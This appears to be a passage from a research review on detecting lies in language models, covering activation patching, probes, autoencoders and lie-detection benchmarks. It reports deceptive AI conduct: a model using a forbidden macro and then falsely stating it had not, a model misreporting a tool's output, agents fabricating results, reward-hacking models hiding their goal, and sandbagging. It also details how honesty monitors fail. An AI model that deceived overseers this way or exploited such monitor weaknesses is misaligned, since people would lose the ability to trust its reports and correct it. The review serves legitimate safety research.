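Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, removed the instruction. They put four open-weight reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, including a card game with bluffing, the sale of a used car with hidden defects, and a negotiation over a job offer. To find where a model commits, they cut its written reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. If 10 of 50 ended in deception before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it, the rate jumped by 0.5. They treated any jump above 0.3 as a commitment.

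At each commitment, they compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model also produced from the same point. They patched selected heads with their activations from the honest sentence and measured the remaining probability of the deceptive one. They selected the heads using only the card game, and needed between 8 heads (0.8% of the total) and 128 heads (8.3%), depending on the model. Patching reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% in new rounds of the card game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Patching the same number of random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

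A model can still deceive with different words when one deceptive sentence becomes less probable. Merrill and Srivastava tested this in one model by steering the same heads for the first 50 tokens and letting it write freely. Deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They point out that the model can commit to deception again once the steering ends.

Depending on the model, only 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive runs contained a commitment, and the experiments cover only those runs. The labels can also count mistakes as deception. In one situation, the model plays a guide who directs someone through a maze and is paid for each instruction. Any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model just navigates badly.

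Patching has an advantage for Matching here because the model produced each imposed value while processing an honest sentence. The combination may still be unnatural, since a few heads hold values from an honest sentence while the rest of the network processes a deceptive one.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent built on Qwen3-14B that has no stated incentive to deceive. The agent receives a task that it can't complete as set, for example because a tool is broken or a file is missing, and may report the problem or make up a result. A detector using only activations from the steps before the agent revealed which it would do separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.894. The AUROC was about the same, 0.904, without the last seven of those steps.

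The detector may succeed early because the agent decides to deceive long before it acts, or because the detector recognises a kind of run that tends to end badly, such as one with many failed attempts. The AUROC was near chance after one step and reached 0.800 only after ten, so the signal isn't present from the start.

Li and colleagues then steered the runs that the detector flagged, and 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs ended honestly. However, the steering changed a different signal from the one the detector read. The detector compares a run with stored examples using a learned, nonlinear measure of similarity, while the steering uses a simple difference between averages.

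### The signal that a claim is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model may fail to detect the mistake, or it may detect it and agree anyway. Only the second would be a knowing falsehood. Pandey (2026) argues for the second in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using evidence from twelve open-weight models.

Pandey ranked each model's attention heads twice, by how differently they respond to true and false statements and by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were on both lists. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were. Setting the shared heads to zero in that model raised how often it agreed with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%.

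The heads thus help the model resist the user, and removing them causes falsehoods rather than preventing them. In the earlier notation for the two ingredients of a lie, they seem to carry t (whether the model takes a claim to be true) and not a (whether it asserts the claim). But removing them did not make the model worse at judging statements, so it must have another source for t. Pandey reports the same stability in Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after the removal. That is weak support if the task was a choice between true and false, because guessing would also score 50%.

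Pandey uses "lying" for any signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. When the models lied on instruction, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was less consistent, ranging from 25% of the top heads in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B. When models agreed with users on matters of opinion, many of the same heads were active but wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual error. As with the worm's neuron, which fired in bursts in one experiment and steadily in another, finding the same head in two settings doesn't satisfy Matching if the head does something different in each.

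### Parts that make up for each other

Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages changed the behaviour of Mistral-7B, but not of the 70-billion-parameter models. The heads may still contribute to sycophancy in large models, because removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy. Other heads also write along this direction, so their contribution remains when only a few heads are ablated but is lost when the direction itself is removed.

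A network can also actively compensate when part of it is removed. When Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often changed its output in a way that partly made up for the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper.

Researchers can detect whether later parts of a model compensate for a removed part by comparing that part's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it. Suppose a head adds 3 directly to the log-odds of a false answer, but ablating it lowers them by only 1. Later parts must have raised their combined contribution by 2 in response, so the ablation effect alone would make the head look less important than it is.

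If ablating a signal has no effect, the signal may be irrelevant or the model may have a backup. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases by ablating several candidate signals together, but only if they have already found the backup.

### Tracing a circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, try to find the routes by which a model reaches its answer. They train a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, built from about 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

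For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California ones taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps required adding the new features more strongly, mostly when the new place was not an American state.

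In one case that comes close to lying, the model has to evaluate an expression involving the cosine of 23423, which it can't easily do, and the user says they got 4. The model works backward from 4, divides by 5 and presents the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Changing the user's answer changed the model's supposed calculation to fit, and suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. The experiments therefore cover CR2* and CR1i on a single prompt, with a route between them. The graph doesn't show why the model used the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

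They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and to conceal this goal. A feature for these biases was active in 100 of 100 short dialogues, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced how often the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem, from about 48% to about 12%. A monitor that read the feature could detect the goal but not which statements are lies, because the feature was active in every dialogue tested. The experiments also did not trace how the model produces its denials.

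The same model puts chocolate in recipes, and the graph for this behavior showed an alternative route. The bias features contributed only weakly, while ordinary cooking features had a stronger influence, apparently because training had hardwired the habit. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

These experiments are weakest on matching. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, although the features are never negative in ordinary use. Suppression therefore does more than remove a feature, and its effect may overstate the feature's normal role. The method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

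### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace features with sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R turns that text back into an activation. Training makes the average of

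‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. After training, the texts let the reconstructor recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers start both copies from training on summaries, which helps to keep the output in plain English.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's texts described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. In another case, a rigged tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 as if the tool had agreed. The texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph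 confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and gave its own answer more weight than the tool's. The graph supports their account of where the number came from, but not their reading of the model's intent.

The texts also allow a kind of steering. The researchers edit a text, run both versions through the reconstructor and take the difference Δ as a direction. They then change the activation to

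h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

In one test, the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steering at a single token made odd answers much more common. Steering in a random direction had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the steering probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

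Dividing by ‖Δ‖ discards the size of the difference between the two reconstructions, and the researchers set the strength α separately. With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Checking Matching would require comparing the vector's length with how much activations differ between ordinary prompts.

The researchers also worked from the top down on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For example, when they made test scenarios more realistic, the texts mentioned testing less often, as the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. These comparisons resemble CR2*, although nobody can directly observe whether the model thinks it is being tested.

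The texts often contain invented details. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several tokens. Readers can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but they have no such check on a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the method is too expensive for large-scale monitoring. It seems best suited to generating hypotheses for an auditor to test. In one game, auditors looking for a model's hidden motivation without seeing its training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it.

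| Study and signal | Reading (CR2*) | Removal (CR1i) | Addition (CR1e) | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, 12 heads | Chosen by ablation, not by reading | Met for instructed lies | Not tested | Zero may be an unusual value |
| Huan and colleagues, lying direction | Met | Partly met | Tested mainly on prompts that ask for lies | Plausible in two dimensions |
| Merrill and Srivastava, selected heads | Modest, using other features | Met for one sentence, weaker in free writing | Not tested | Good for each head alone |
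| Li and colleagues, run-level signal | Met | Partly met, with a different signal | Steering toward honesty only | Strength chosen by the researchers |
| Lindsey and colleagues, bias features | Always on in dialogue | Met for odd behaviours, not for denials | Not tested on denials | Not met, since values turn negative |

None of these signals has yet passed all four tests for lying, and CR1e is the most common gap. Researchers have mostly wanted to make models more honest, so they have had little reason to make an honest model lie.

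### How interventions can mislead

Even a signal that passed all four tests might not be a component. One reason is that patching along a direction may switch on a part of the network that is normally dormant, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in a 2023 paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a layer has two activations, c and d. Activation c is 0 in honest answers and 2 in lies, but no later layer uses it. Activation d is always 0 in ordinary use, but a positive value would push the model toward the false answer and a negative value toward the true one. Another part of the model produces the lies. A researcher studies the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, along which honest answers score 0 and lies score √2.

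| Run | (c, d) | Score along v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | (0, 0) | 0 | True |
| Ordinary lie | (2, 0) | √2 | False |
| Honest answer, patched to the lie's score | (1, 1) | √2 | False |
| Lie, patched to the honest score | (1, −1) | 0 | True |

The signal along v differs between lies and honest answers. Adding it produces a falsehood, removing it restores the truth, and its values during both interventions exactly match those that occur naturally. Yet neither c nor d contributes to a normal lie, because c has no effect on the output and d never varies in ordinary use. Checking Matching only along v is a mistake, because checking d separately would show that both interventions gave it values that never occur naturally.

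Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out some good explanations, and that the illusions Makelov's team found in practice came from how the team had trained and evaluated its directions. That dispute is about how often the problem arises, but the arithmetic shows that it can. A direction that researchers find by searching for the largest effect on the output seems especially prone to it.

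Under a standard called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can map its activations onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable and changing the matching activations have the same effect. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm in this way if the map is allowed to be complicated enough. In one experiment, they found perfect maps for language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task.

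A researcher with a flexible enough map could therefore find a "lie variable" in a network that had never learned anything. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which may be false. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control. If the search succeeds there too, the map is producing the "lie variable" rather than finding something the model learned.

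### Standards for a whole explanation

Philosophers have proposed stricter standards for explanations of entire mechanisms. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, locating each in some part of the network, and then recomposing the parts to see whether they reproduce the behaviour.

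Kästner and Crook's example is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the network's early layers combine simple edge detectors into lines and lines into curves. They used artificial images that varied in colour and fill to test a rival explanation, that the neurons recognise particular curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the proposed design. The new detector responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this last step as a severe test, since a wrong account of the design would probably have failed it.

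By this standard, the sets of attention heads identified in the studies of lying are localisations. To recompose a lie, researchers would have to build weights by hand that take in a question and a motive to mislead, recall the right answer and produce a convincing wrong one. They would then have to check that these weights fail in the same places as the original model. Detecting curves is a far simpler task, and the curve detector already involves more than 50,000 parameters.

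Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace its causes step by step, and make claims that could turn out false. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's own. Suppose a model lies that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It might recall "Canberra" and then replace it, or it might go straight to a well-known Australian city. Both explanations predict "Sydney", but only the first predicts that "Canberra" will appear at an intermediate step, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment. A monitor that compares what a model recalls with what it outputs needs the first explanation to be right, because under the second the model never recalls the correct answer.

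Mechanistic interpretability assumes the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. If it is false for lying, researchers could still read, ablate and add a signal of lying, but they could not give a full account of the circuit behind it.

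## Why a probe can fit its training cases perfectly and reverse on others

Before researchers can ablate or steer a signal of lying, they have to find it and work out what it represents. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two probes separated all six training responses but disagreed about a new one. A few more varied responses might have shown which probe was right. Sometimes, though, no number of further training cases would help, because the labels fit two descriptions equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to isolate this problem.

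### A game with allies and rivals

In each trial, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code from the user's message, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't find the answer by recognising a letter.

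Some models were instructed to deceive rivals, while others learned to do it through reinforcement learning. In the original version of the game, a model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival. It lost 1 point for deceiving an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth.

| Trial | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
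| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to decode the secret bit using only ally trials. On these trials, the secret bit always equals the answer the game calls for, so a probe for the called-for answer would be trained on the same activations and labels and would come out the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which of the two it measures, because the labels agree there too. An auditor who has never caught a model lying is in much the same position, with only honest answers to learn from.

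A simplified formula shows how such a probe can go wrong. Let T be 1 when the secret bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and let A represent the called-for answer in the same way. If the activations carry both, a linear probe might compute

score = m·T + k·A

On ally trials A equals T, so the score is (m + k)·T, and any m and k with a positive sum separate the trials perfectly. On rival trials A equals −T, so the score is (m − k)·T. If k is larger than m, every rival trial with a secret bit of 0 scores higher than every rival trial with a secret bit of 1. The probe then reverses on rival trials, even though it made no errors in training and the activations still contain the truth.

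### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On rival trials, a researcher can evaluate the ally-fitted probe in two ways. As a truth probe, it should give higher scores to trials where the secret bit is 1. As a probe for the called-for answer, it should give higher scores to trials where that answer is 1, which are exactly the trials where the secret bit is 0. Switching from one reading to the other reverses the right order for every pair of trials. Any pair that counts as correct under one reading counts as wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both. On rival trials, therefore:

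AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Four rival trials are enough to check this.

| Rival trial | Secret bit | Called-for answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Comparing each of trials 1 and 2 with each of trials 3 and 4 gives four pairs. A truth probe should score trials 1 and 2 higher, but this happens in only one pair, where the scores are 5 and 4, so its AUROC is 0.25. A probe for the called-for answer should score trials 3 and 4 higher, which happens in the other three pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

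Jayabahu found the same sum at all 751 combinations of run and layer, but this only confirms that the code works, since the sum follows from the labels. The sum still matters for how people describe a failure. A report that a truth probe has dropped to 0.25 suggests that the model is hiding the truth, but the researcher could have used the same scores to report a fairly good probe for what the model is supposed to say.

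### What happened in trained models

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning and learned to deceive rivals in every trial. At the last layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, across three training runs with different random seeds. Jayabahu then trained a second probe on both ally and rival trials, again with the secret bit as the label. Its AUROC on the same held-out activations was 1.000 in all three runs.

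Adding rival trials rules out a probe that follows the called-for answer, because the two labels differ on those trials. In the simplified formula, m − k now has to be positive as well as m + k. Many combinations of m and k still meet both requirements, so mixed training doesn't identify a unique truth direction. In four reward-trained models, the angle between the first probe's direction and the mixed-trained probe's direction was between 54 and 58 degrees at the last layer, whereas only reversing the first probe's sign would have made it 180 degrees.

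The ally-fitted probe worked well in earlier layers of the same Gemma model but started to fail at around layer 24 of 42. In one run, its AUROC was 0.000 from layer 29 onward. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They pointed out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts might track either the correct answer or the output the model was about to give. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

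Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on cases like those in training as it does at its best layer. The rule's great advantage is that it needs no labelled lies. It relies on a rough pattern in these models, that the right answer becomes readable before the model's output is determined. But the range of usable layers can be narrow. In one of Jayabahu's Llama models, the ally-fitted probe was perfect only in layers 10 to 13 of 32.

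Some ally-fitted probes didn't reverse. In two reward-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their AUROCs at the last layer were 0.815 and 0.969. Each model gave rivals the same value in every trial, which looked like deception about half the time because the value was false whenever the secret bit was different. When Jayabahu trained the same Llama model with a larger step size and batch size, it learned to deceive rivals every time, and the ally-fitted probe's AUROC fell to 0.056.

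How often a model deceives rivals doesn't predict whether the probe will reverse. An instructed Gemma model deceived rivals in 80% of trials, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.015. An instructed Mistral model deceived rivals in every trial of a simpler version without the letter code, and its probe scored 0.970, although the model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The probe reversed in every recorded run where the model was almost always honest with allies and almost always deceptive with rivals. Under perfect aliasing, then, a probe may or may not reverse, and nobody can tell which from the ally trials.

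### Frozen and refitted probes

A similar problem affects comparisons between models or prompts. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. When a new ally-fitted probe was trained for each wording, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had made the model hide the truth. When one probe was trained on a reference wording, frozen, and applied to the other fourteen, AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

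The gap was largest for a wording on which both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. Both probes used identical activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Anyone who refits a probe after each stage of a model's training and sees its AUROC collapse should first check whether a frozen probe collapses too.

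Frozen probes can also fail where refitted ones succeed. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both allies and rivals in the original game to a version where the model has to work out the bit itself. In a reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes.

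### Limits of the game

The mixed probe was trained on 700 trials and the ally-fitted one on roughly 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them using equal amounts of data. More ally trials could not have separated the two labels, but they might have shifted the probe toward a different mix of them. The experiment therefore shows that the secret bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

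A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma model playing this version, the mixed probe did no better than chance through layer 16 and was perfect from layer 24, whereas a stated bit was already readable at layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model deceived rivals only 55% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time. Three attempts to train a model to play this version with reinforcement learning failed.

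The results also show what can be decoded from the model, not what it uses to produce its answers. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering with the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In an instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu steered at layer 32 and looked at rival trials where the secret bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the mixed one. The mixed direction was better for reading the truth but had less influence on what the model said. A possible explanation is that the ally-fitted direction partly tracks the coming answer. The experiment can't establish this, because the steering pushed every trial the same way and may simply have biased the model toward answering 1.

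### Other cues that accompany lying

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* reports a failure that shows how much the training contrast matters. On one set of lies told under pressure, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains this or other failures of published deception probes.

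The standard probe's training labels record which instruction the model received, but a user of the probe wants to know whether the model lied. If a model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one, and the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree on this fraction of the trials that call for a lie:

agreement = ½ · [(1 − h) + d]

For a model that always obeys, h is 0 and d is 1, so the labels agree completely. For one of Jayabahu's Llama models, h was 11.8% and d was 68.8%, which gives 78.5% agreement. Trials where the labels disagree can show which label a probe follows. Jayabahu used such trials from a Gemma model that sometimes disobeyed an instruction to deceive. Two probes were trained on different selections of instruction wordings, and each was tested on a wording left out of its training. Their AUROCs for ranking actual lies above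 honest answers were 0.607 and 0.080, so the second probe usually ranked honest answers above lies. In another check, the responses stated no value, so none could be a lie, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

Negation causes a similar confusion, and Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on it. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler set out to build a detector that would also work on negated statements. They found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along another when they are negated, and that this two-dimensional pattern appears in several Llama and Gemma models. Jayabahu compares negated statements to rival trials because adding them to the training data separates a general truth signal from one that depends on the form of the sentence.

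In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether two deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B respond to the setting rather than to an intent to deceive. They collected responses that look deceptive but that they considered honest. The probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in which the model was being sarcastic, playing a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or reciting an actor's line. The probes flagged fewer than 36% when the model was translating or paraphrasing a deceptive line, so deceptive content alone doesn't explain the false alarms. When the model played a medieval peasant, a probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the responses and one trained on instructions flagged 4%.

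Whether all of these are errors depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts the model's default belief, so by their definition an alarm about a wrong answer in a game could be correct. Researchers have to choose a definition before they can say which cues are spurious.

### Making the rival explanation fail

von Klinski and colleagues tested three rival explanations by building datasets where each one conflicts with the truth. They applied eight existing probes, and an adapted version of one of them, to Llama-3.3-70B.

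| What the probe might track | How the test sets it against the truth | Probes below chance, of nine |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the response is | Earlier rounds reward wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes more likely | 1 |
| What the current persona believes | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way | 1 |
| Whether the response follows instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "[11]" and "(13)" | 8 |

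Eight of the nine probes tended to rate an incorrect answer in the correct brackets as more truthful than a correct answer in the incorrect brackets. The exception ranked every pair in reverse on the test of persona belief, with an AUROC of 0.000, so its success here isn't reassuring. Training teaches models both to be honest and to follow instructions, which may be why honesty and instruction-following are so easy to confuse.

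The researchers then made a probe whose training data breaks this link. In some examples, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, even though that answer disobeys the instruction. The probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which isn't surprising, since the researchers had designed its training data with these confusions in mind.

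The new probe's performance on role-play is better evidence. In the first version of the test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from characters such as a flat-earther, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions. In the second version, both answers followed the same character's instructions. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 on the first version to 0.438 on the second, and one based on asking the model whether it lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The new probe scored 0.980 on the first and 0.976 on the second.

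*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

Another way to remove clues in the prompt is to collect honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in their test with misleading hints by sampling up to 16 answers to each hinted question. They kept only the questions that produced both kinds of answer, between 197 and 601 per model. The prompt then no longer reveals the label, but the deceptive answers are the ones that follow the hint, so a detector of hint-following would also do well on this test.

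None of these repairs required a circuit account. Jayabahu's mixed probe and von Klinski and colleagues' new one are still ordinary linear probes, and the evidence for them is still evidence of decodability. The repairs changed the training cases, and choosing those cases depended on having a particular rival explanation in mind. Choosing them is easy in Jayabahu's game, because the rules define both the truth and the called-for answer. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

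Outside such a game, nobody has a complete list of the other things a probe might be detecting. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking the model whether it lied was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests. But when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions, its AUROC was 0.171, far below the chance level of 0.5. The researchers conclude that the probe is probably responding to something they have not identified.

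## How honesty monitors perform on new kinds of lies

Researchers can measure how often a probe goes wrong even if they can't list every cue it might have learned. They train a monitor on some kinds of lies and test it on others. Since late 2025, several groups have done this at scale, with results ranging from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and three colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liars' Bench holds 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open-weight models produced them: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

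The datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of them. In the convincing game, a model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In gender secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The two harm-pressure datasets use questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity that the model can answer. In one, the model picks a wrong option when the context is harmful, and in the other it denies knowing the answer.

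The benchmark scores detectors by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate)

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a monitor that flags either nothing or everything. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold, which Kretschmar and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored close to 0.5 on most of the datasets. They did worst on denied knowledge, where the probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at Llama's middle layer generally ranked the same lies above honest replies, but none of the lies exceeded the threshold.

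Moustafa and colleagues looked more closely at the Mistral model, comparing logistic-regression probes trained on lies from other sources with probes trained on half of the dataset in question. The table gives AUROCs, with depth as a share of the model's layers.

| Dataset | Trained on other lies, 20% depth | Trained on other lies, 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
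| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, wrong choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations differ between lies and honest answers in every dataset, but the transferred probes mostly fail to detect the difference. Moving to a deeper layer improved the result on the convincing game but reversed it on wrong choices, so a builder who chose the layer using the first dataset would have made the result worse on the second. A more flexible probe that also uses products of pairs of activations averaged 0.42, against 0.47 for the plain one. The last column isn't quite a fair comparison, because those probes use the model's state after a follow-up question.

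Al Zami and colleagues found one problem with the data on denied knowledge. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials, so flagging every reply that denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without access to activations. A probe trained on this dataset could also do well by detecting denials. They therefore also tested detectors on only the replies that consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

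Such a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so to tell the two apart, they took 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can. They put the same denials after each question and computed the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. It may not track knowledge, though, because a text classifier could also tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. When they allowed 1% false alarms on each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors they tried missed more than half of the lies on every model.

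Bad labels may explain some of these failures. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key behind Llama's wrong-choice data. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the key is wrong, a supposed lie may be Llama's sincere and correct answer. Cooney and colleagues also doubt that the gender-secret models hold their beliefs firmly. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody mentioned it, one of these models assumed the learned gender only 49% of the time.

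### From prompted lies to trained ones

To get lies with more trustworthy labels, Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of model organism on each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They dropped one organism that didn't lie consistently, which left 13. One kind invents citations when asked about AI safety, and another underperforms at mathematics in English. All of them deny the behaviour when asked, and a denial counted as a lie only if the organism's written reasoning contradicted it. Some of the trained beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. For example, an organism trained to believe that its user is a woman translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form of the verb.

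They tested four detectors:

- An instruction-pair probe, built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- A new Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?". Its training examples are true and false answers about which country a city is in.
- A classifier that puts 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model after the suspect statement and uses the probabilities of its answers.
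- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the transcript and the reasoning but not the system prompt.

On prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four monitors worked better on more capable models. On the model organisms, the three monitors that don't read the model's reasoning did much worse, even though Cooney and colleagues had trained each one afresh on each organism. The table gives medians.

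| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe's accuracy at its threshold fell more than its ability to rank lies above honest responses. If its false-positive rate stayed at the intended 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies.

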